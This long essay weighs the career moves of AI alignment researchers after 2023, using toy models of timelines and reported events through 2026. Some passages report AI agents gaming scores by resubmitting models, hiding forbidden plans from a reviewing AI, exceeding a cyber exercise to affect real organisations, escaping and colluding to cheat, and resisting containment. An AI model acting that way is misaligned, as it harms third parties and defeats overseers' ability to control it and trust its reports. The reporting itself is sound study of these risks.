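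A researcher in 2023 could reasonably believe that the kind of theoretical work MIRI did would come too late to help. The evidence for dismissing all foundational research was much weaker.

### What one more person adds elsewhere

Poor odds are not enough to justify a move, because the alternatives may have poor odds too. Suppose a researcher can choose theory, which takes 20 years to pay off, or experiments, which take five. If the work is finished before AGI arrives, theory has a 60-in-a-million chance of making the difference between disaster and survival, and experiments have a 30-in-a-million chance. Suppose also that the chance of AGI not having arrived after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the average wait. Each career is then worth:

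*value = chance if finished in time × e^(−years needed / average wait)*

| Situation | Theory (per million) | Experiments (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 30 years | 30.8 | 25.4 |
| Average wait of 30 years, all odds cut tenfold | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Average wait of 10 years | 8.1 | 18.2 |

Dividing all the odds of success by ten still leaves theory ahead of experiments, so pessimism alone is no reason to switch to experiments. Shortening the average wait for advanced AI from 30 years to ten puts experiments ahead, because it cuts the value of theory by 74% and the value of experiments by only 28%. These numbers are invented, but a shorter wait always reduces the value of slow work more than that of fast work.

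But pessimism seldom affects every kind of work equally. Soares thought most experiments avoided the core difficulty. If he was right, a harder problem should reduce the odds of success more for experiments than for theory. Suppose the difficulty halves the odds for theory and cuts those for experiments tenfold. Theory then leads by 4.1 to 1.8, even with an average wait of only ten years. Someone who accepted both of MIRI's claims, that alignment is very hard and that time is short, therefore had a reason to favor theory and a reason to favor experiments. That helps to explain how Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen could write a grim forecast together and then choose different careers.

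Policy work fits the formula differently because it aims to lengthen the wait. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was very excited about the Alignment Research Center's evaluations, but mainly as a way to buy time. If the average wait grows from 10 years to 11, the value of theory in the example rises by 20% and the value of experiments by 5%. Delay therefore helps theorists most, so a field that moves all its theorists into campaigning for delay loses much of the benefit.

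Pessimism can be a reason to leave AI work if it lowers the value of that work but not of the alternatives. Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo debated a related case in June 2022, in the comments on Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). Shah pointed out that if AI has a 99.99% chance of killing everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic matters in only one future in 10,000. If the chance is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value. The higher estimate therefore seems to favour moving money from pandemic prevention to AI. Ngo objected that anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's estimate of the danger should also accept his low estimate of what money can do about it. Near-certain extinction from AI lowers the value of both kinds of work, so it need not change which should be funded first.

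The table also leaves out harm. In the later discussion of *What just happened?*, one participant credited MIRI with a plan that "failed gracefully", because its first step was to understand agency before building anything powerful. Experiments can do more harm when they fail. By early 2023 ChatGPT had shown how much reinforcement learning from human feedback could improve a product, so a researcher joining that work had reason to lower their estimate of its value because it encouraged competition.

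### Whether the researcher's skills carried over

The table assumes that the researcher is equally good at both kinds of work. This was reasonable for most of the beginners on Soares's team, who had little research experience and therefore had few specialised skills to lose. Within months, Alex Turner's work on the maze network also showed that a mathematician could become a productive experimenter.

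Established theorists had more to lose by switching to experiments. Someone three times as productive at theory as the researcher in the table would be worth 24 per million by staying in theory, even with a ten-year wait, compared with 18 per million in experiments. Abram Demski and Vanessa Kosoy had each spent years developing their own lines of theory, so they could accept the case for short timelines and still have good reason to stay.

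### What happens if everyone leaves

A choice can be right for one person but wrong if everyone makes it. Suppose a field has 300 researchers, with 20 in theory and the rest in experiments. Within each group, every 1% increase in staff adds a fixed amount of progress, and that amount is 30 times larger for experiments than for theory. If *n* people work on theory and *m* on experiments, one more theorist adds about 1/*n* units of progress and one more experimenter adds about 30/*m*.

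| Theorists remaining | Value of each theorist | Value of each experimenter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.107 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.103 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.102 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.100 |

At the start, any theorist can double their contribution by leaving. After about ten have left, the advantage disappears. But if all 20 make this calculation and leave on the same day, the field will have no theorists, even though each would have been right to leave if the others had stayed. They could avoid this by leaving one at a time and tracking how many remain, or a funder could pay ten of them to stay.

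Nobody kept a reliable count in 2022 and 2023. MIRI still employed its agent-foundations team, so someone who left theory in 2023 could reasonably assume that a core would remain. That assumption became less safe when MIRI announced its new priorities in January 2024. The reader who had counted so few original approaches thought many policy projects and established research programmes were good bets, but worried about the growing push towards them and wanted the field to put a larger share of its effort into people developing their own approaches.

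Returns may also diminish more slowly than the table assumes. Soares argued in early 2023 that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that four times as many skilled people would not finish in a quarter of the time, because each capable newcomer pushes in a new direction. On that view, theorists' chances of success would be largely independent. If each had a 1% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 18% with 20 theorists and 9.6% with ten. Losing half the theorists would roughly halve the chance of success, so the field could not spare any large group of them.

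When people leave a small group, those who remain lose colleagues and possible mentors. Soares could give Kwa's team only one week in six. Each experienced theorist who left made it harder for beginners to find out whether they were good at the subject.

### How independent the judgements were

People who gave up on theory could point to others who had done the same. That agreement is strong evidence only if they reached their conclusions separately. Suppose a careful judge is twice as likely to give up on theory when it is hopeless as when it is promising. One person's judgement then doubles the odds that theory is hopeless, and 20 independent judgements multiply them by 2²⁰, or about a million. If 19 of the 20 people copied the first, the odds still only double.

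Most cases lie between these extremes. When *n* people estimate the same quantity, such as the chance that alignment fails, and every pair of estimates has a correlation of *r*, their average is as reliable as that of a smaller number of independent estimates:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)*

If the opinions of 20 people have a correlation of 0.5, they are equivalent to 1.9 independent opinions. Twenty researchers who read the same essays, work in the same offices and talk to the same few experts may provide only about as much evidence as two people who formed their views independently.

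People can also all make the same choice without deferring to any expert, which economists call an information cascade. Suppose theorists decide one after another whether to leave, and can see what earlier people did but not why. Each also has private evidence that is right two times out of three. The first two leave. The third has evidence in favour of staying, but the two departures outweigh it, so the third leaves too. Everyone after that is in the same position and leaves regardless of their own evidence. If twenty people leave this way, they have acted on the evidence of two, and one time in nine that evidence misleads both. Publishing detailed reasons helps to prevent this, because later people can weigh the reasons instead of counting the departures.

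Garfinkel worried especially about deference to Yudkowsky. He thought "deference cascades" might be making people, particularly newcomers, more frightened than the evidence justified. He had encountered the view that Yudkowsky was virtually the only person who could think clearly about the risk, so he listed some of Yudkowsky's past forecasts. At about 20, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would destroy humanity by default. In 2001 he thought his small team might build a transhuman AI by around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate he pictured a few programmers with modest computing power writing an AI that rapidly improved itself. Later progress instead depended on enormous amounts of computing power and data.

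Garfinkel admitted that he had picked the examples to show a bias, and that a full list would make Yudkowsky's record look better. Ngo replied that anyone who breaks new ground will make some bad forecasts, and that cautious people have cleaner records partly because they predict less. He thought most people in effective altruism should take Yudkowsky's ideas more seriously, while correcting for overconfidence. Garfinkel later wrote that he should have either dropped the post's overall claim about how much to defer or defended it more explicitly.

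Ngo worked out how much such deference might matter. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of the main claims behind his research and everyone else gives them 10%. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's figure to correct for overconfidence, then gives it 30% of the weight, arrives at:

*0.3 × 45% + 0.7 × 10% = 20.5%*

This roughly doubles the estimated value of the research, which Ngo considered a small difference when so much else is uncertain. Shah thought the two experts' views on what to fund could differ by factors of thousands. For someone choosing between theory and experiments, an expert's reasons are more useful than the expert's probability of doom, because lowering the odds of success by the same proportion for both doesn't change which one ranks higher.

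Kosoy, whose theoretical work MIRI had praised in 2020, described what looks like a real case of excessive deference. Commenting on John Wentworth's *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), an essay on why the field neglects hard problems, she wrote that when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that anything resembling agent foundations was doomed. She added that MIRI's pessimism also encouraged people to think that if MIRI was right, everyone was doomed anyway, so they might as well assume it was wrong. Kosoy thought MIRI had made important progress, but also blamed it for poor organisation, an echo chamber and too little attention to earlier research. If she is right, MIRI's failure is weak evidence against the whole subject.

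Kosoy stood to benefit from separating her field from MIRI's failure, but the record supports her, because Soares's 2020 verdict covered only the engineering-heavy programme.

There are also signs of independent thinking. The six people Soares mentored heard much the same arguments, yet they split between experiments, policy and theory. Turner switched to experiments while rejecting much of MIRI's case. One commenter on Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin* had already written a private list of disagreements with Yudkowsky, and found that it overlapped a good deal with Christiano's. That is better evidence of independent thinking than if the commenter had only endorsed Christiano's list. But people who think for themselves are more likely to publish their reasons than people who follow others, so the record probably makes the field look more independent than it was.

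### Searching where the light is

Wentworth's essay explains the move away from theory without relying on pessimism or deference. It begins with the joke about a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. Wentworth, a theorist himself, thought that most people in AI safety were likewise working on easy problems instead of those that might determine whether humanity survives.

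Part of his explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice chooses eliciting latent knowledge, realises she is getting nowhere and moves to technical governance. Bob chooses debate between AI models, produces some small results and keeps going. Funders can see Bob's results but can't easily tell whether they bring anyone closer to safety.

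Repeated selection of this kind can shift a field toward easier problems. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between a hard problem and an easy one. After six months, 10% of those on the hard problem have results, compared with 60% of those on the easy one. If funders renew only the grants that produced results, five people remain on the hard problem and 30 on the easy one. After another round at the same rates, about 97% of those left are working on the easy problem, even though nobody has changed their mind about which problem matters more.

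Companies can select ideas in the same way. In another of Wentworth's examples, the head of an AI company consults two safety thinkers. One believes that alignment is incompatible with a race to AGI, while the other's view can be loosely read as allowing one. The company adopts the second, more convenient view and makes it even more convenient by simplifying it.

Wentworth also thought that individuals "flinch" from hard problems. Carol, another imaginary newcomer, is studying how to learn what an AI knows. She realises that the AI could tamper with the sensors people use to check on it, and briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors. She sees no way to start, so she returns to something easier and justifies it later, perhaps by saying that she is making useful partial progress or that future AI systems will handle the hard part.

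The selection model is more persuasive than the flinching model because it relies only on how grants work. Wentworth conceded that the easy problems might still be the right ones under the selection model. The flinching model is hard to test because anyone who holds it can treat any reason a researcher gives as a rationalisation. Wentworth apologised for being unfair to the people he described. He did not try to prove that their work missed the point, and referred readers to earlier essays by himself and Soares.

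Readers disagreed about whether researchers flinch from the hard problems. One said about 90% of the alignment researchers they knew were doing work that looked useful for the main problem, and named Redwood Research, METR and the Alignment Research Center as good examples. Another said researchers used to admit openly that the real problems were too difficult and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority chose comfortable work. These readers knew different people and had different ideas of what counts as useful, so their impressions are weak evidence.

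Other replies questioned the examples. One objected that nobody had proved that debate or eliciting latent knowledge must fail, and that people often give up on a method at the first obstacle. Another warned that theorists can make the opposite mistake and persist for years with an irrelevant problem or a doomed approach. Since theorists disagree about which problems are central, most of them must be at least partly wrong. This reader guessed that such persistence had set alignment back about as much as working on problems because they were easy.

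Wentworth blamed recruitment through university effective altruism clubs, which he thought attracted fairly typical science students. He believed that the hard problems required roughly the technical knowledge of a physics PhD, and that short courses could not replace years of study. Someone familiar with MATS admissions answered that only about 20% of participants in the previous four programmes were undergraduates, and that about half were working professionals. That corrects Wentworth's picture of who joins, but doesn't show that they have the knowledge he wanted. If he is right about the training required, a theorist can switch to experimental work much faster than the field can train a replacement.

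Leo Gao thought Wentworth was asking too much of the field, since most work in any subject is poor. Critics had dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching, and some of the most important papers on larger language models attracted little notice at first. Gao thought interpretability might likewise become the method that works, or lead nowhere. Wentworth largely agreed about interpretability, but said it might be on track to handle the core problems only if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

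Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel helped to organise ILIAD, a theory conference that Wentworth had praised, but he disliked the essay's blanket dismissal of other work. He feared that antagonising experimenters would make theory harder to promote. Kosoy replied with an argument for theory that doesn't require Wentworth's low opinion of experiments. She said that experimental alignment research was valuable too, but that far more people were already doing it, so an extra theorist would now add more than an extra experimenter.

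### Feedback as a reason to choose a problem

One reader said they had always sympathised with the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight, and simple arithmetic shows why. He should search wherever he is most likely to find the keys in the next hour. That chance is the probability that the keys are there multiplied by the probability that he will spot them if they are. Suppose he thinks there is an 80% chance that the keys are in the dark park and a 20% chance that they are on the lit street. If an hour's search would find keys lying in the park 2% of the time and keys lying on the street 90% of the time, his chance of finding them is 1.6% in the park and 18% on the street.

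| Next hour of searching | Chance of success in the park | Chance of success in the street |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.6% | 18% |
| After one failed hour in the street | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| After two failed hours in the street | 2.0% | 0.2% |

In the streetlight joke, a man searches for his keys under a streetlight even though he knows he dropped them in the park, so his search is pointless. Wentworth's criticism likewise depends on researchers knowing, or being able to find out, that the easy problems do not contain the answer. In 2022 and 2023 Christiano and Soares had read the same arguments and disagreed about this, so an experimenter could reasonably start with the easy problems. The experimenter also needs a point at which to stop, just as a man unsure where he dropped his keys should spend two hours under the light and then go to the park. A funder who renews every project with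 visible results may never notice that a search has failed.

Feedback also keeps long arguments from going wrong. If a line of reasoning has ten steps and each is 90% likely to be right, the whole argument has a 35% chance of being right. If a test after each step lets the researcher find and correct nine out of ten errors, the chance rises to 90%. After a year without such feedback, Kwa had good reason to want it. But the test has to measure something relevant. Wentworth asked whether a result would still matter once other parts of the alignment problem had been solved and the systems had changed. An experiment can give quick, clear answers that would no longer matter by then.

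Engineers have often built things before they understood the theory behind them. People built steam engines before anyone worked out thermodynamics, and aeroplanes before they understood flight well. That is a good precedent for experiments on current models, where failures are survivable. It is less reassuring about the first system that could kill everyone, because engineers learned to build safer boilers partly from boiler explosions.

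A physics doctoral student asked Wentworth's readers what this meant for someone choosing a career. The student expected AI to kill everyone, had a record of solving problems without the right background, and was willing to be an underpaid assistant to a theorist. But the student knew of no obvious place to apply except MATS, and feared ending up doing the kind of work Wentworth criticised. One reader advised against MATS, arguing that it would use up the student's motivation and push them towards fashionable topics, whereas $30,000 a year would pay for independent thinking from scratch. Others recommended MATS for its mentors and critics, and noted that the student could drop the assigned project afterwards. The case for working alone is stronger for this student than it was for Kwa's team, since someone who has already solved hard problems is more likely to notice when they are stuck.

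## What the evidence of 2024 to 2026 says about the moves

A bad decision can turn out well, as when someone bets their savings on red and wins. Career moves in alignment are also hard to judge by their results because so many of them relied on the same forecast. If 200 people took up experiments in 2023 because they expected powerful AI within ten years, its early arrival would prove all 200 right, but it would count as only one successful forecast.

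Later events can still show whether the beliefs behind a move were true. The belief that time was short has held up well. In an interview (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano saw a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, companies could have an AI able to overthrow the government within a year. In the earlier invented example, theory needs 20 years and experiments need five. Cutting the average wait for AGI from ten years to five raises the value of experiments from about twice that of theory to ten times. But quick work helps only if it makes AI safer, and the evidence on that is more mixed.

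### What experiments produced

AI systems did most of the work in the most striking recent success for experimental safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). These included flattering users, making false statements that contradict what the model has learned, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

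For each problem, four agents surveyed the published methods, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. It then trained the model for about half an hour on one chip and received a score on three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfection that the method had closed:

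*share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)*

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to close some of the gap on every test to score above zero. A method that closed half the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 33% but a geometric mean of zero.

On all ten problems, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further test the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for seven of the problems from 28 safety researchers. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Each agent cost about $4 an hour, and each researcher $150.

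That comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the top score would still be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The unseen test is better evidence, since the agents could not tune their methods to it.

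In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours, the Opus model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The audit covered only the ten problems Sonnet was trying to fix, so it does not measure overall alignment. In the main study, the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A few tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI system that reviewed their proposals.

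These results count in favour of the people who took up experiments. The agents built on methods and tests that experimenters had published, and Chen and colleagues cite recent experimental papers co-written by Turner, Hubinger and Hebbar. But the results also suggest that a person doing this kind of work today adds less than they would have in 2023, because an agent can do much of it for a few dollars an hour.

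The agents also need a test with a clear score. Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to research that people find hard to check, such as work on overseeing models more capable than humans. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so experiments on them would be slow. Alignment could then keep improving but fall behind capability, where feedback is easier to get.

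Evaluations have produced a different kind of result by revealing misbehaviour in models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes an exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 11% to 35%. The test exposed a serious fault, but it also gave the model the opportunity to do harm.

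### Why current models are safe

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that misalignment in the company's models posed little risk of catastrophe. It reasoned in part that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would very likely have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from most other kinds of misalignment.

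Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was probably low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review, written for METR, was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

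A model that is safe because it is weak becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model would do catastrophic damage if it could, and a 2% chance that it could. The risk is 0.4%. If the chance that it could do the damage rises to 50%, the risk rises to 10%, even though the model is no worse aligned.

AI abilities are improving quickly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra, formerly of Open Philanthropy and now at METR, did not work on that investigation, but gave a personal opinion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for dramatic acceleration. That threshold requires progress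 at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, with AI as a plausible cause.

METR's reviews are therefore weak evidence that alignment research has made current models safe, but good evidence that evaluators do useful work. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) flatly denies that it is. METR's staff have friends at AI companies and share a building with some of those companies' employees, and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access. Those are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but its ties to the industry have not stopped it from harshly criticising Anthropic's methods in public.

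### Ngo's case against alignment work at AI companies

Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, published two retrospectives on the alignment field in 2026. In the second, *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to speed up AI at all three leading companies.

At OpenAI, John Schulman developed WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. Ngo remembers Schulman arguing that it was an alignment project because a model that could look things up would be more honest, and several safety-minded researchers joined. WebGPT became the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, which someone on the team described to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". DeepMind paid little attention to large language models until Geoffrey Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued for them. Irving helped start Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and then led work on Sparrow,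 a chatbot trained with human feedback. Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a way to study alignment, which required Anthropic to build one.

Some people justified this work by the risk of an "overhang": if developers leave chips, money or known methods unused, somebody may later exploit them all at once and cause a dangerous jump, so it can seem safer to make progress early. Ngo objects that early progress is safer only if something else slows progress later. Someone improving algorithms may assume that a shortage of chips will do that, while someone else is working to increase investment in chips, and eventually people concerned about safety have found a reason to speed up everything.

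Christiano has defended his work on human feedback by arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo counters with an OpenAI result in which people preferred answers from a small model trained with human feedback to answers from a model more than 100 times larger that had learned only from examples. Beth Barnes of METR pointed out that the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of human feedback, because the small model had been trained on the judgements of the people who rated it. Ngo accepts that this is plausible but doesn't think it changes much.

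Most of these events came before the career moves of 2023, and many of the researchers involved were hopeful about existing methods. The events are therefore evidence about the risks of company work rather than the effects of pessimism. Ngo thinks Anthropic is repeating the mistake by trying to automate alignment research, because a model that gets better at alignment research will also get better at AI research in general. Chen and colleagues' agents are part of this work.

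Ngo is not confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world, but he objects to giving great power to people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals, or to a community that does not hold them to account. He now prefers research that aims at deep scientific understanding, and is excited about agent foundations. He thinks Christiano's case for prosaic alignment overlooked the possibility that companies build AGI with existing methods and researchers align it using a deeper theory of intelligence.

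One reader replied that capability was much easier to advance than alignment, and that telling people AGI mattered was bound to make some of them race to build it. If so, perhaps no strategy open to the field would have done much better. Another argued that the world now has a leading company, Anthropic, that takes the danger of an AI takeover seriously and would probably support a pause. Both replies weaken the claim that alignment researchers made things worse, but neither supports the forecast many of those researchers made that their work would help alignment more than capability.

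Jan Kulveit objected that the field rarely rewards restraint. In early 2023, his research group discussed several ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their reasoning. It published none of them and went back to studying agents made up of other agents. Kulveit thinks the group could have grown and become better known by pursuing those ideas, but it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Wentworth answered that the choice is easy for anyone who remembers that faster progress could kill them and everyone they love. Kulveit doubted most people can keep that danger in mind, because their beliefs shift towards whatever their work rewards. If he is right, judging the moves by their visible results undervalues the people who chose not to speed up AI.

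Some people have since left the companies. Irving found the arguments for safety work at AI companies correct in many cases but "uneasy to live in day to day", and went to the UK AI Security Institute. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), Benton argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety, and thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as OpenAI's.

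### What governments had done by December 2026

MIRI had asked governments for a halt, or at least an off switch. In January 2024, Lisa Thiergart doubted that campaigners would win substantial regulation within one to three years. Nearly three years later, her forecast looks about right.

In the United States, six companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The deadline implements voluntary commitments from September. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes a licensing rule for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies.

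Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November. TNW's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk and that neither the United States nor China signed it.

| What people hoped for | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| An international halt | No agreement |
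| Legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project | None of these measures provides them |
| Monitoring of advanced chips | US licences restrict Chinese access but do not cap training |
| Outside checks on AI companies | Auditors due by 31 December under voluntary commitments |

Outside checks have come furthest, and METR had tried its methods inside four companies months before the September commitments. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the incidents of that summer, when AI agents hacked other companies, did more than campaigning to bring about those commitments. Resistance to regulation remains strong. *Trump warns against robust regulations* (Bloomberg, 2026) quotes the president telling foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Anthropic had drafted its own bill, which leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was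 not sure it would be better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law.

The lack of a halt is little evidence about whether MIRI was right to try for one. Bourgon had thought success very unlikely from the start. If MIRI's plan had a 3% chance of success, it would still fail 97 times out of 100, so its failure barely helps distinguish it from a plan with no chance.

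### Whether alignment has turned out to be easier

A few researchers became much more hopeful. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, formerly of Redwood Research and FAR.AI, quit his safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The next month, David Dalrymple of the British funding agency ARIA cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even with no further progress on alignment. Taking the middle of each range, his estimated odds of human survival rose from about 1.2 to 1 to about 14 to 1, a gain of about three and a half bits in Yudkowsky's unit of dignity.

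The optimists give two main reasons. The first is that language models learn so much about human values from their training text that developers do not have to teach those values from scratch. This would not persuade Soares, who expected models to understand morality whether or not they cared about it. The second is that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, which contradicts the 2022 premise that there may be no second try. Garriga-Alonso argues that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, because building one is so expensive and progress has been so smooth.

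More cautious researchers accept part of this. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) lowers the estimated chance that a model becomes coherently misaligned just from learning to predict text, from 5–10% to 1–5%, but treats other dangers as unresolved. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) guesses that the work of aligning AI is 10–20% done and will probably take less effort than the Apollo programme but more than making steam engines safe. It still concludes that the field is not on track to finish in time.

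Others replied that the hardest part has not begun. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman, and Hubinger agreed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research said that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that much of this would start to break down once models were far beyond human ability. Christiano told Patel that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. He said the hope is that AI systems will find a solution while progress is at its fastest.

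This bears on Garriga-Alonso's argument because even smooth progress can be too fast for developers to learn from their failures. If AI doubles the pace of research, they have half as long to learn from each failure before the next, stronger model arrives.

Events later in 2026 were less reassuring. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that the agents that got loose at OpenAI over the summer had also worked together to cheat on tasks. In September an Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). In November, Axios's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) reported that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Both companies had found these models hard to contain or control in internal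 tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

"Many" could mean a small share of the staff, and the fears concern models that outsiders cannot examine. But these employees had seen stronger systems than Garriga-Alonso and Dalrymple could have seen when they changed their minds. The incidents partly support both sides. They show that companies have not learned to make their best models behave, as the pessimists expected, but they also gave developers failures to study without killing anyone, as the optimists expected. The two sides disagree about how long failures will stay that small.

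### AI mathematics and the value of theory

AI's recent results in mathematics are a reason to look again at foundational research. In December 2026, for example, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

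Many people gave up on agent foundations because it was too slow, but slow research gains most when all research speeds up. The table uses the invented example again, with an average wait of five years for AGI.

| Speed of research | Theory (per million) | Experiments (per million) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 1.1 | 11.0 |
| Four times faster for both | 22.1 | 23.4 |

Theory almost catches up with experiments, and it could overtake them if AI speeds up proofs more. That seems likely where an experiment requires researchers to watch an agent work for days.

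MIRI's aim was deconfusion, and much of the difficulty lay in finding the right question. The comparison overlooks this because it assumes that proving theorems takes most of the time. The invariant subspace problem already had an exact statement, so it was clear what Claude's solution had to show. Nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI to keep its goals as its understanding of the world changes. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem about trustworthy successors follows from its definitions, but people still have to judge whether a successor that fits those definitions deserves trust. AI mathematicians are therefore likely to help most with problems that MIRI had already stated mathematically, such as the Löbian obstacle.

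Ngo's case for agent foundations does not depend on these results, and he might see a danger in using them. He thinks that if companies had tried to automate alignment research a few years ago, especially by improving models' conceptual reasoning, they could easily have invented today's reasoning models along the way.
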